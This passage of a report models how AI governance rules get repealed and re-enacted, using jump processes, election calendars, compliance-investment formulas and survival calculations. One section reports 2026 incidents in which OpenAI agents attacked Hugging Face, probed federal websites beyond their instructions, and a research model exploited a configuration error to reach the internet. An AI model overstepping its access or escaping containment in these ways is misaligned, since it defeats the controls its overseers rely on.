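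Uncertainty about the repeal rate does not justify leaving repeal out, however, because that sets the rate to zero, and the record contradicts zero more clearly than any other low value. In the example, a rate of zero would make the strict law look far safer than the milder one, at 9.5% against 26%, and would hide the fact that the comparison depends on the law surviving. Testing a range of rates also involves a hidden judgement, because the analyst must decide where the range ends. An analyst who tests rates from 0 to 0.8 but not 50, at which the average rule would last a week, has already used evidence about how governments behave.

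## How can policy shocks be put into a model?

A policy shock changes how strict governance is by an amount that can differ each time, while a regime switch moves governance between levels of strictness that the modeller set in advance. Regime switching suits cases where a government revokes an order outright, but shocks suit partial changes, such as Colorado's replacement of its AI act with a narrower law, because the modeller doesn't have to classify the result as strict or lax. Shocks can occur at random, follow the political calendar or result from events inside the model.

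### A strictness index that jumps

To include shocks, a modeller can let the governance variable g jump at random times and drift back to its usual level after each jump:

dg = κ(g* − g) dt + J dN

As before, g runs from 0 for fully lax rules to 1 for fully strict ones, and dg is its change over a short time dt. The other terms are:

- g* is the mean, the level to which governance drifts when nothing disturbs it.
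- κ is the speed of return. The gap between g and g* halves every 0.69 ÷ κ years.
- dN is 1 at the moment a shock arrives and 0 at all other times. Shocks arrive at a hazard rate of λ.
- J is the size of the shock, which the program draws at random each time. A positive J tightens governance and a negative J loosens it.

The following path uses hypothetical values of 0.5 for g*, 0.5 a year for κ and 0.2 a year for λ. Governance starts at 0.5. At the end of year two, a serious incident leads to emergency rules, and g jumps by 0.4 to 0.9. Exemptions and weak enforcement then erode the rules, bringing g down to 0.59 by the end of year five. A new government then cuts it by 0.5, to 0.09, and over the next five years it climbs back to 0.47. With the example's catastrophe hazard of 0.05 − 0.04g a year, the probability of catastrophe over the decade is 26%. It would also have been 26% without the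 shocks, because their effects almost cancel out.

The speed of return matters as much as the size of the shock, because a shock adds the equivalent of J ÷ κ years of full strictness in total. The jump of 0.4 adds 0.8 years when κ is 0.5, but four years when κ is 0.1. Shocks that tend to go in one direction also move the long-run average of g away from g*, by λ ÷ κ times the average J. If the shocks above loosened governance by 0.25 on average, g would average 0.4 instead of 0.5. Both formulas are approximate when shocks are large, because the program has to keep g between 0 and 1.

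A constant arrival rate λ makes sense when the modeller can't predict what will cause the shocks. At 0.2 shocks a year, a decade has two on average, but 14% of runs have none and 5% have five or more. But the jump equation needs a mean, a speed of return, an arrival rate and a distribution of shock sizes, whereas a two-regime chain needs only two rates. The record of AI policy is too short to estimate all four, so the extra detail is worthwhile mainly when partial policy changes would affect the result.

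### The political calendar

Elections make repeal much more likely at some times than at others. Even long-established rules can follow the political cycle. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of the US system for designating financial firms as systemically important. Regulators tightened it in 2023 and proposed partly reversing that change in 2026.

Suppose a strict law faces a repeal rate of 1.0 a year in the first year after a change of party and 0.05 a year at all other times, and that an election has an even chance of changing the party in power. These numbers are hypothetical. Over the four-year term after the election, the law's chance of survival is exp(−4 × 0.05), or 82%, if the same party stays in power, and exp(−1 − 3 × 0.05), or 32%, if it loses. The average is 57%. A constant repeal rate of 0.14 gives the same four-year survival but very different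 dates:

| Year after the election | Chance of repeal in that year, calendar-driven rate | Chance of repeal in that year, constant rate of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| All four years | 43% | 43% |

With the calendar-driven rate, nearly four-fifths of the repeals come in the first year. If no new rules replace the repealed ones, governance is lax for an average of 1.4 of the four years, compared with 0.9 at the constant rate. A law that takes effect three years before a new term begins also has a 57% chance of lasting four years, but most of its repeal risk falls in the fourth year.

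To program this, the modeller draws the winner of each scheduled election and raises r for a year if the party changes. The dates are fixed, so a US model, for example, should put the next possible change of president in January 2029, barring a death or resignation.

A rate of 1.0 gives a 63% chance of repeal within the year, which might suit a law that the winning party campaigned against. It is far too high for the average executive order, which has only about a 4% chance of repeal each year even after an opposing party wins.

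### Incidents and quiet periods

Policy can also respond to events that the model itself produces. Incidents raise the enactment rate, and quiet periods raise the repeal rate. One way to include both effects is to add a stock of public alarm, S, to the model. Suppose each incident adds 1 to the stock and half of it drains away every year. The rates could then be

a = 0.1 + 0.5S and r = 0.4 ÷ (1 + S)

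With these hypothetical numbers, a lax regime has a 10% chance of new rules within a year if there have been no recent incidents, and a 37% chance just after an incident. Under strict rules, the repeal rate is 0.2 a year just after a single incident and rises to 0.36 after three quiet years. If strict rules also make incidents rarer, the model tends to cycle between lax and strict regimes, because fewer incidents mean less of the alarm that keeps the rules in place.

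Climate researchers have built a much larger model of this kind. *How to model society's response to climate change* (Moore, 2022) describes a simulation that Moore and her colleagues published in *Nature*. Their model calculates future policy, which most climate models take as given. Emissions warm the climate and change the weather people experience, which may change their views on climate policy. Political institutions turn public opinion into measures such as a carbon tax, which in turn affect emissions. Eight feedbacks connect the model's six components.

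The team simulated 100,000 possible paths for policy and emissions. More than 90% of them lead to warming of between 1.8 °C and 3.0 °C by 2100, compared with 3.9 °C if there were no climate policy. The most common cluster, with 48% of the runs, reaches 2.3 °C. How readily political institutions respond to the public is among the factors that most affect the outcome. According to UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, a small change in this responsiveness, or in public support, can sometimes set off a cascade of feedbacks that drastically changes the emissions path.

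In a similar model of AI governance, AI incidents would take the place of the weather. But the feedback would probably be less stable, because warming persists after governments adopt climate policies, while effective AI rules might reduce incidents within months. Calibration would be difficult too. Moore's team wanted long-term global data on opinion, policy and behaviour, but these do not exist, so they calibrated their model to one series on public opinion and carbon prices, and to a study of Sweden's carbon price. Encouragingly, emissions in the most common cluster are close to earlier estimates based on countries' Paris Agreement pledges, which the team had not used.

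### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI tightened and then loosened its own constraints twice in 2026. In July, its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause. OpenAI said the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

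In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days, which means it began on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites that summer.

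The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Two endings in that time imply a repeal rate of about 29 a year, roughly a hundred times the estimate for AI policies since 2023. Yearly time steps would be too coarse to show these pauses in a model, and monthly steps could show each only as a partial slowdown. Even if all progress had stopped during both pauses, the company would have lost only 7% of a year.

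Some of the tightening outlasted the pauses. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the jump equation, an incident like this would cause a large jump in g that fades within weeks and a smaller, lasting rise in g*.

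The restart was at least partly a response to evidence, since OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. But the company set that standard and judged whether it had met it. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

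The US government responded differently. Condon reports that President Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers with China but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A model should therefore have separate feedbacks for companies and governments. Two pauses at one company are too few to estimate either feedback, although OpenAI expects to pause again.

### A simulation of shocks to governance

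How quickly a system recovers from a shock may depend on how strict governance was beforehand. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) tests this using a system-dynamics model with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance (which includes social legitimacy) and conflict. Its coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. The simulation compares moderate governance, no governance and over-governance, and applies shocks to trust, physical conditions and governance in each case.

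| | Coexistence index without shocks | Response to shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | Recovers from all three within 4.0 to 7.4 time units |
| No governance | 0.320 | Returns quickly to a state with high conflict |
| Over-governance | 0.352 | Recovers quickly from trust and physical shocks, but takes 85.0 time units after a governance shock |

The over-governed system thus takes at least 11 times as long to recover from a governance shock as the moderately governed one. Chakraborty concludes that excessive governance can make a system fragile, but barely explains why. It is probably because little besides governance supports the over-governed system. In the sensitivity tests, coexistence depends most on the benefits that people and AI provide to each other. Over-governance suppresses AI development, and many of those benefits with it, so after a governance shock the system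 may not recover until governance does.

Chakraborty did not estimate the parameters from data, and the time units do not correspond to months or years. Chakraborty scripted the shocks and left random ones to future work. The result is therefore only a reason to test whether κ should be lower when governance is very strict. A short recovery time can also be misleading, because a system can return quickly to a bad state, as it does in the case without governance.

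Some shocks may have permanent effects. In Chakraborty's model, 52.5% of a grid of starting values for AI development and governance lead to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which neither side benefits much. A large enough shock could move the system from values that lead to one outcome to values that lead to another. The jump equation can't reproduce a permanent shift like this because it always pulls g back towards the same mean.

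### Reversals that correct mistakes

Repealing a mistaken rule is an improvement, but so far a repeal has mostly been counted as a loss of protection. A model should therefore separate reversals that respond to evidence about a rule from those that would happen regardless of the evidence.

Suppose that half of all strict rules are mistaken, and that a government that responds to evidence repeals mistaken rules at a hypothetical rate of 0.29 a year and sound ones at 0.05. Over four years, it repeals 69% of the mistaken rules and 18% of the sound ones, or 43% of all rules. The election in the earlier example also removes 43% of all rules, but it removes the same share of mistaken and sound rules. The number of repeals alone therefore doesn't show how many were corrections. In practice, it is also hard to separate repeals prompted by evidence from those prompted by a change of government, since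 a new government may repeal a rule because it reads the same evidence differently.

A quiet period is weak evidence against a strict rule, because the rule may have caused the quiet. Suppose dangerous AI causes an average of one serious incident a year under lax rules and one every four years under strict rules, while safe AI causes one every ten years under either. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely then sees two years without an incident. Their probability that AI is safe rises to 86% if the rules were lax, but only to 57% if they were strict.

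Mehta proposes tying safeguards to the pace of AI progress instead. They would tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods, much as banks' capital requirements can vary with the growth of credit. They could also tighten at once if an AI system crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The proposal would make reversals more predictable, but its main index depends partly on how much autonomy and reach AI systems have. Safeguards that restrict either could therefore lower the index and cause their own relaxation.

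In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that may prove harmful. People learn about the danger both by scaling the technology up and by waiting. The regulator caps how far it can grow in each period and adjusts future caps as information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how far its interests differ from society's. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

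Going slowly is valuable because it keeps the option to stop. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a harm of 8, and nobody can undo its deployment. Deploying it now is worth 1 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome is true but reduce the benefit by 5%, waiting is worth 4.75, because society can then reject the technology if it is harmful.

The technology level and the cap never fall in this model, so the regulator can only change the pace. A cap that was too strict causes some delay before it is loosened, but tightening one that was too loose does not undo what companies have already built. The argument therefore supports adjusting rules in response to evidence, but not repealing them at random, which could allow irreversible scaling just before bad news arrives.

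Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, worry more about rules that prove hard to remove. They argue that regulation tends to stay in place once passed, so governments should avoid regulating too much now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. They favour rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, and definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed S.B. 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. Changing the threshold would have required a new law.

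Capacity is also slow to build, as Winter and Bullock point out, so a repeal that disperses an agency's staff may take years to undo. They also describe a reversal that seems to have had little to do with evidence about the rule. A proposed US rule would have required about five companies to report on their most advanced models every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although some conservatives disputed the rule's legal basis. The government eventually abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

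Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for caution depends on technology being hard to reverse, while Winter and Bullock's argument for restraint depends on regulation being hard to reverse. A higher repeal rate weakens the second argument. If the repeal rate is 0.27 a year, as estimated from recent AI policies, a mistaken strict rule would last less than four years on average. If it is 0.003 a year, as estimated from state ballot measures, the rule would last more than 300 years on average.

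## What changes when developers expect rules to be reversed?

While a strict law is still in force, a company that expects its repeal may delay compliance, wait for the next election before spending money, buy chips to use once the rules are gone, or lobby for an earlier repeal. A law can therefore protect people less if companies doubt that it will last. A model that only switches rules on and off misses this effect because it assumes that companies react once a law is in force and ignore how long it may last.

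### What a compliance investment is worth

Suppose a company can buy a system that automates the safety tests and record-keeping that a strict law requires. The system saves the company c a year, but only while the law is in force. If the law is permanent and the company discounts future savings at rate d, the system is worth c ÷ d.

If a repealed law never returns, the owner of a system earns c a year until repeal, which happens at a yearly rate r and wipes out the system's whole value, V. With a discount rate of d, the expected yearly return must equal dV, so dV = c − rV, which gives V = c ÷ (d + r). The risk of repeal therefore has the same effect on V as adding r to the discount rate.

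If the law can return, at enactment rate a, the system keeps some value even under lax rules. Call its value V₁ in the strict regime and V₀ in the lax one:

dV₁ = c − r(V₁ − V₀)

dV₀ = a(V₁ − V₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives V₁ − V₀ = c ÷ (d + a + r). Putting this back into the second line gives V₀, and adding the two results gives

V₁ = c(d + a) ÷ [d(d + a + r)]

The table uses the example's hypothetical rates, r = a = 0.25, with c = 10, d = 0.05 and a system that costs 100.

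| What the company expects | Formula | Value | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is permanent | c ÷ d | 200 | Yes |
| Repeal is final | c ÷ (d + r) | 33 | No |
| The law can return | c(d + a) ÷ [d(d + a + r)] | 109 | Yes |

The prospect of re-enactment more than triples the system's value, even though the current strict spell has the same expected length in both cases. Repeal lowers the value from 109 to 91 if the law can be re-enacted, and from 33 to zero if it cannot. At a discount rate of 5%, savings twenty years away still count for more than a third of their face value, and the law will be in force for about half of that period. The system is therefore worth about half the 200 it would be worth under a permanent law, plus a little more because the law is in force at the start. A modeller who allowed for repeal but not for re-enactment would greatly overstate how much companies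 hold back.

The result depends on how long the system lasts. If new AI models make it obsolete at a rate of 20% a year, the effective discount rate is 0.25 and the three values are 40, 20 and 27. Re-enactment then adds only 7, because the system will probably be useless by the time the law returns. Software written to test one generation of models may become obsolete this quickly, but trained staff and secure data centres should keep their value for longer.

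### Reforms that investors do not trust

Economists studied the same problem in developing countries during the debt crisis of the 1980s. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, models an entrepreneur who can move capital into an activity that a reform has made more profitable. Moving in has a cost, and so does moving out again if the government reverses the reform. The extra yearly return the entrepreneur needs is

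discount rate × entry cost + reversal rate × (entry cost + exit cost)

The second term acts as a tax on investment, even if the entrepreneur doesn't dislike risk. Rodrik supposes that entry and exit together cost three-quarters of the value of the capital. A reversal rate of 10% a year then has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return, and a rate of 20% the same effect as a 15-point tax. A reform that raises returns by 10 points would discourage investment overall if it created a reversal rate above 13.3%.

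These figures apply when the reversal is large enough to make the entrepreneur leave. After a smaller reversal, the capital stays where it is and earns less. In that case, with a reversal rate of 10% and a discount rate of 2.5%, investors demand 80% (0.1 ÷ 0.125) of the compensation they would need if the reform had already collapsed. Rodrik attributes this outsized response to the assumption that a collapsed reform never revives. If reforms also revive at a rate of 10% a year, the share falls to 44% (0.1 ÷ 0.225) under the formula for a law that can return.

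Rodrik's reforms remove a burden on investors, whereas a strict AI law usually adds one, but both involve an investment that pays off only while the policy lasts. More encouragingly, in the small-reversal case, capital that has already moved stays in place after the reform ends. Likewise, a developer that built a security team under a strict law may keep it after a repeal if dismissing the team would save little.

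Expectations about repeal can also be self-fulfilling. In Rodrik's model, investment creates groups with an interest in keeping the reform, so more investment lowers the chance of reversal. As a hypothetical example for an AI law, suppose the repeal rate is 0.05 if companies buy the compliance system and 0.50 if they don't, with the enactment rate still at 0.25. If every company expects the others to buy, the system is worth 171, more than its cost of 100, so they all buy and the law tends to last. If every company expects the others not to buy, the system is worth 75, so nobody buys and the law tends to be repealed. The repeal rate therefore depends on what companies believe at the start, which the modeller has to assume.

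The evidence for these effects is weaker than the theory. Rodrik reviews studies that link economic instability to low investment and growth. In one of them, Patrick Conway's study of Turkey from 1962 to 1986, private investment fell when real interest rates were more volatile. The effect was strongest in manufacturing, where investments are probably hardest to undo. But interest rate volatility is only an indirect measure of doubts about policy, and Rodrik concedes that much of this literature involves searching for a specification that works.

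### Waiting and rushing

With constant rates, a company gains nothing by delaying the purchase of a compliance system while the law is in force. Waiting is worthwhile when the company knows that a decision on the law is coming. Suppose a vote in a year will either make the law permanent or permanently end it, with equal probability. Buying the system now for 100 brings expected savings of 105, a gain of 5. If the company waits for the result and buys only if the law survives, its expected gain is 48. It loses a year of savings but avoids spending 100 on a system it may never need. In a model with an election calendar, compliance spending should therefore fall before close elections and recover afterwards if the law survives.

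The same reasoning applies to rules that legislators have adopted but companies need not yet follow. Suppose the company has to pay for the system a year before the law takes effect, and that if the law is abandoned, the company faces an ordinary lax regime, from which strict rules may still return. The system is worth 104 today if the law takes effect on time and 86 if it doesn't, so the company expects to break even only if the chance of an on-time start is at least 78%. Of the five recent AI policies that reached or came close to the end of a waiting period, only two took effect on schedule. If the company uses that 40% rate as its estimate, the system is worth 93 and the company does not buy it.

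Uncertainty about policy can speed up investment as well as delay it. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compare two kinds of random tax policy. In one, taxes vary continuously, following geometric Brownian motion. In the other, they stay constant for a time and then jump. Greater uncertainty discourages investment when taxes vary continuously, but it can make companies invest sooner when taxes jump, probably because a company that waits may miss a favourable tax rule that is in force today.

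For AI, the favourable rule is often a lax regime. Suppose a company could start a large training run now and make a profit of 100, or wait a year for cheaper chips and make 110. At a discount rate of 5%, the delayed run is worth 105 today, so the company would wait if it were sure that governance would stay lax. But at the example's enactment rate of 0.25, the chance of no new rules within the year is 78%. If new rules would block the run for good, waiting is worth only 81, so the company starts now.

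An expected repeal can thus weaken compliance under strict rules, while expected enactment can speed up development under lax ones. Both effects may raise the catastrophe hazard, and a model that gives each regime a constant hazard misses them. Hassett and Metcalf's comparison also implies that choosing between a regime-switching model and a continuously varying strictness index can reverse the direction of companies' modeled response to uncertainty.

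### Stockpiling and lobbying

A company held back by a compute cap could stockpile chips before repeal. Whether this pays depends mostly on how soon the company expects repeal. If idle chips lose value at a rate of k a year, each unit of value on the day of repeal is worth r ÷ (r + d + k) today. With an r of 0.25, a d of 0.05 and a hypothetical k of 0.30, this factor is 42%. To justify the purchase, a chip's value at repeal, before depreciation, would have to be about 2.4 times its price. If repeal seems about six months away, so that r is 2, the factor rises to 85% and the required value falls to 1.2 times the price. Stockpiling should therefore surge shortly before an expected repeal. It can start earlier if the company can rent the chips to customers in the meantime.

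Compute stockpiled under strict rules makes the lax regime that follows more dangerous, as in Davidson's objection to Plan A that compute keeps growing during a pause. A model can represent this with a stock of unused compute that grows faster when the expected repeal rate rises and is drawn down for research after a repeal.

Companies gain less from successful lobbying when rules can be reversed. Suppose a strict law costs a company 10 a year. If the law would otherwise be permanent and will never return once repealed, repeal is worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200. If governance keeps switching at the example's rates, immediate repeal is worth only 10 ÷ 0.55, or about 18, because the law might soon have been repealed anyway and may soon return. A company would therefore pay much more for a final repeal than for an ordinary one. A national law that prevents states from passing new rules is one way to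 get closer to a final repeal.

Companies that have already invested in compliance have less reason to lobby for repeal. If the law costs an unprepared company 15 a year and a prepared one 5, an immediate repeal is worth 27 to the first and 9 to the second. The prepared company may even want to keep the law because it burdens unprepared rivals more. This is Rodrik's mechanism at the scale of a single company, and it is a reason for modellers to let the repeal rate fall as compliance spending accumulates.

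### Disbelief in climate and monetary policy

Victor and Bosetti (2010), in *Politics and Economics of Second-Best Regulation of Greenhouse Gases*, estimate how much doubt about whether climate policy will last could cost. They use WITCH, a model of the world economy, energy use and climate in which governments and companies plan ahead. An ideal policy that stabilises carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million costs 1.58% of gross world product. The cost of the policy rises by 12% in a more realistic version, where fast-growing economies such as China accept limits only in 2030 and the poorest countries only in 2050, and neither group can trade emission permits until it accepts limits.

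Victor and Bosetti then reduce how far ahead countries and companies can see the limits coming, from 20 years to 15, 10 and 5. With five years of foresight, the extra cost is about six times as large, or roughly 70% above the ideal policy. Most of the increase comes when foresight drops below about a decade. Countries that have yet to act spend nothing on breakthrough energy technologies until the limits appear. Their spending then surges, but the total remains lower than with more warning.

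The limits in this model always take effect on schedule and are never repealed, so the 70% measures the cost of late preparation and can't be converted into the effect of a given repeal rate. The model also holds total emissions constant, so disbelief raises costs without changing the climate. With an AI law, a government might have to accept weaker safety measures or postpone the law if companies can't prepare in time, and disbelief would then raise the catastrophe hazard.

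Victor and Bosetti suggest that governments can gain credibility by acting before an international agreement binds them. In their scenarios, adopting national limits early would be rational for China if it led Chinese companies to expect international rules and invest accordingly. A modeller of an AI treaty could represent a similar commitment as a lower expected repeal rate in the countries that move early.

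The closest match to the two-regime example comes from monetary policy. Davig and Leeper (2007), in *Generalizing the Taylor Principle*, study a central bank that switches between two regimes according to a Markov chain. When inflation rises, the bank raises interest rates by more than the increase in inflation under the strict regime and by less under the lax one. People in the model know the current regime and the chances of a switch, and they set prices and spend accordingly.

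If each regime lasts five years on average, inflation in the strict regime is 9% to 15% more volatile than if that regime were permanent. The central bank follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what people expect. Shorter lapses can have an even larger effect if they are severe. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that the bank stops responding to inflation altogether, for a year on average, inflation in the strict regime is 45% more volatile after demand shocks and 65% more volatile after supply shocks.

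Davig and Leeper call these "expectations formation effects". They are larger when a switch is more likely, when the other regime lasts longer, and when it differs more from the current one. Similarly, in the compliance formula, the value lost to possible repeal grows with r and shrinks as the enactment rate a rises, because faster enactment shortens lax spells.

Like Hamilton, Davig and Leeper object to treating a policy change as permanent, and they apply this objection to what people in the model believe. These beliefs also affect how a model should be calibrated. If companies comply less with strict rules because they expect them to be reversed, a catastrophe hazard measured while those rules are in force will overestimate the hazard under permanent strict rules.

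### Adding expectations to the two-regime example

The example's strict hazard of 1% a year assumes that companies comply fully. Suppose instead that companies can make many compliance investments, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 200, and that each saves 10 a year under strict rules. Companies make every investment that costs less than it is worth. They make all of them if they think the law is permanent, 55% if they think it can be repealed and later reinstated, and 17% if they think repeal is final.

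If g, the strictness of governance in practice, equals the share of investments made, the hazard in a strict year is 0.05 − 0.04g. The last column below shows the probability of catastrophe in a run with six strict years and four lax ones.

| What companies expect | Investments made | Hazard under strict rules | Probability of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is permanent | 100% | 1.0% a year | 23% |
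| The law can be repealed and return | 55% | 2.8% a year | 31% |
| Repeal is final | 17% | 4.3% a year | 37% |

The three runs have the same laws on the same dates. The numbers are hypothetical. The assumption that all protection comes from these investments makes the effect of expectations as large as it can be, because some rules, such as a ban on a particular training run, need no investment to work. The assumption that all protection disappears with the law works in the other direction. If companies in the middle row kept their systems running after a repeal, the hazard would be 2.8% throughout and the probability 25%.

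Companies' expectations need not match the rates that drive the simulation. A modeller can give companies the true rates or let them learn from earlier events in the run, in which case each repeal makes them less confident that the next law will last.

### Are AI developers like other firms?

Companies could have saved money by waiting to comply with recent AI rules, because governments abandoned or postponed the diffusion rule, Colorado's AI act and the EU's high-risk duties before their main requirements applied. These reversals do not show that companies did wait. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies' compliance hiring, spending or product plans before and after the first signs of a postponement, ideally using similar companies that the rules did not cover as a control group.

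The economic models also assume that each firm is too small to affect policy. Rodrik's self-fulfilling collapse depends on many entrepreneurs who cannot coordinate. Frontier developers are few and can see what the others are doing, so they may find it easier to settle on compliance. But each is also large enough to influence the repeal rate, so r depends partly on what it chooses to do. A developer that dislikes a law might avoid investing in compliance because its unreadiness strengthens the case for postponement. It can also go to court, as xAI did in Colorado.

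A developer that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years has a high effective discount rate, so it cares little about a law that might return long after that. It also has more reason to rush development while rules are lax, because if a training run is blocked later, it could lose the lead as well as a year's profit. But racing could encourage early compliance if a developer that wasn't ready when strict rules returned would have to stop while its rivals continued.

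Developers may also invest in safety for reasons unrelated to the law, as OpenAI did after the incidents that led to its 2026 pauses. Such spending should depend less on the expected repeal rate, so a modeller should apply the compliance formulas only to measures a company would not take without a law.

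## How do results differ from those of fixed or steadily rising governance?

The effect of reversibility depends mainly on what the modeller compares it with. In the two-regime example, the ten-year probability of catastrophe is 9.5% under a permanent strict law and 22.5% if governments can repeal and re-enact strict rules. Compared with a constant hazard with the same average, reversibility lowers the probability by about half a percentage point. The hazards and rates are hypothetical, so these figures show how the models differ and are not forecasts.

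### Survival when the hazard switches

To get these results, a modeller needs the probability of surviving ten years when the hazard itself changes at random. Let x be the probability that governance is strict and no catastrophe has happened yet, and y the probability that governance is lax and none has happened. Repeals and enactments move probability between x and y, and catastrophes remove it from both:

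dx/dt = −(r + 0.01)x + ay

dy/dt = rx − (a + 0.05)y

The matrix behind these equations is the transition-rate matrix, Q, with each regime's catastrophe hazard subtracted from its diagonal entry:

| From | To strict | To lax | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.26 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Lax | 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

Each row now adds up to minus the hazard instead of zero, because catastrophes remove probability from that regime. The probability of surviving for t years is

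S(t) = x₀ exp((Q − Λ)t) 1

where x₀ is a row with the starting probabilities of the two regimes, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the hazards and 1 is a column of ones. For a matrix M, exp(M) means I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 and so on, and most numerical software has a function for it. Mandjes and Spreij (2016), in *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes*, derive this formula for a company whose risk of default depends on the state of the economy.

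The columns of their matrix add up to zero, rather than the rows, so their formula is the transpose of this one. Mixing the two conventions still gives the correct result when r equals a, so the example would not reveal the mistake. But with r at 0.4 and a at 0.1, the correct probability of catastrophe from a strict start is 29.6%, while the mixed-up formula gives 70.8%. The higher figure is impossible, because even ten unbroken years of lax rules give only 39.3%.

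With two regimes, the modeller can also do the calculation by hand. If the strict and lax hazards are h₁ and h₂, and h₀ is the average hazard at the start, then

S(t) = A exp(−k₁t) + (1 − A) exp(−k₂t)

- k₁ = u − √(u² − w) and k₂ = u + √(u² − w)
- u = (a + r + h₁ + h₂) ÷ 2
- w = rh₂ + ah₁ + h₁h₂
- A = (k₂ − h₀) ÷ (k₂ − k₁)

In the example, k₁ is 0.0292 and k₂ is 0.5308. A is 1.038 for a strict start, 0.959 for a lax start and 0.998 if the two starting regimes are equally likely. After ten years the second term is almost zero, so the probability of survival from a strict start is about 1.038 × exp(−0.292), or 77.5%, and that of catastrophe is 22.5%.

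*On Pricing Basket Credit Default Swaps* (Gu, Ching and colleagues, 2012) provides a useful check through a different method, based on the total time spent in one of the regimes. If T is the number of strict years in the decade, survival in the example is exp(−0.5) times the average of exp(0.04T). To find that average, the method uses the time of the first switch. Either the switch comes after the horizon, or it comes earlier and the same problem starts again from the other regime with less time left. From a lax start, the average of exp(0.04T) is 1.18, so survival is 0.607 × 1.18, or 71.6%, which matches the result from the matrix formula.

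### Models with the same average hazard

Suppose every model has an average hazard of 3% a year, halfway between the strict and lax hazards. The reversible model has this average if it is equally likely to start under strict or lax governance.

| Model | Probability of catastrophe over ten years | Standard deviation of the share of time under strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard fixed at 3% | 25.9% | 0 |
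| Hazard falls steadily from 5% to 1% | 25.9% | 0 |
| Governance switches at the example's rates | 25.4% | 0.28 |
| Regime drawn once at the start and kept | 24.4% | 0.50 |

The first two models give the same probability because it depends only on the cumulative hazard, H, which is 0.3 in both. Reversing the trend, so that it rises from 1% to 5%, would also give 25.9%, although the order would matter if the danger were concentrated in a short period.

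In the other two models H differs from run to run, which lowers the average probability of catastrophe. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because survival, exp(−H), is a convex function of H, meaning that its curve flattens as H rises. If the regime is drawn once, H is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half. Survival is 90.5% when H is 0.1 and 60.7% when H is 0.5, which averages 75.6%, compared with 74.1% when H is 0.3 in every run. The average is higher because reducing H from 0.3 to 0.1 raises survival by 16.4 percentage points, while increasing it to 0.5 lowers survival by only 13.4.

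A good approximation for the gap is

exp(−average H) × variance of H ÷ 2

When governance switches at the example's rates, the variance of H is 0.0128 and the approximation gives a gap of 0.47 percentage points, compared with an exact gap of 0.48. When the regime is drawn once, the variance is 0.04 and the gap is 1.5 points. Switching has a smaller effect because most runs contain both strict and lax years, which partly cancel out.

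The comparison holds the average hazard constant, so every repeal that adds lax years is balanced by an enactment elsewhere. It therefore does not show that repeals make the world safer.

### Models with the same starting regime

A modeller usually knows which regime is in force today and wants to know what happens if it can change. In that case, the averages are no longer equal, and the differences become much larger.

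| Start | Model | Average strict years out of ten | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict rules last for ever | 10 | 9.5% |
| Strict | Rules can be repealed and re-enacted | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Strict | Repeal is final | 3.7 | 29.2% |
| Lax | One-way model: rules can be enacted but never repealed | 6.3 | 21.3% |
| Lax | Strictness rises steadily from 0 to 1 | Equivalent to 5 | 25.9% |
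| Lax | Rules can be enacted and repealed | 4.0 | 28.4% |
| Lax | Lax rules last for ever | 0 | 39.3% |

Across all the models in the table, more strict years mean a lower probability of catastrophe. When governance starts strict, making it reversible more than doubles that probability, almost entirely because the average run spends four of the ten years under lax rules. A constant hazard of 2.6% a year, the average over the ten years, would give a probability of 22.9%. The higher average hazard therefore adds 13.4 percentage points, and the random timing of policy changes subtracts 0.4.

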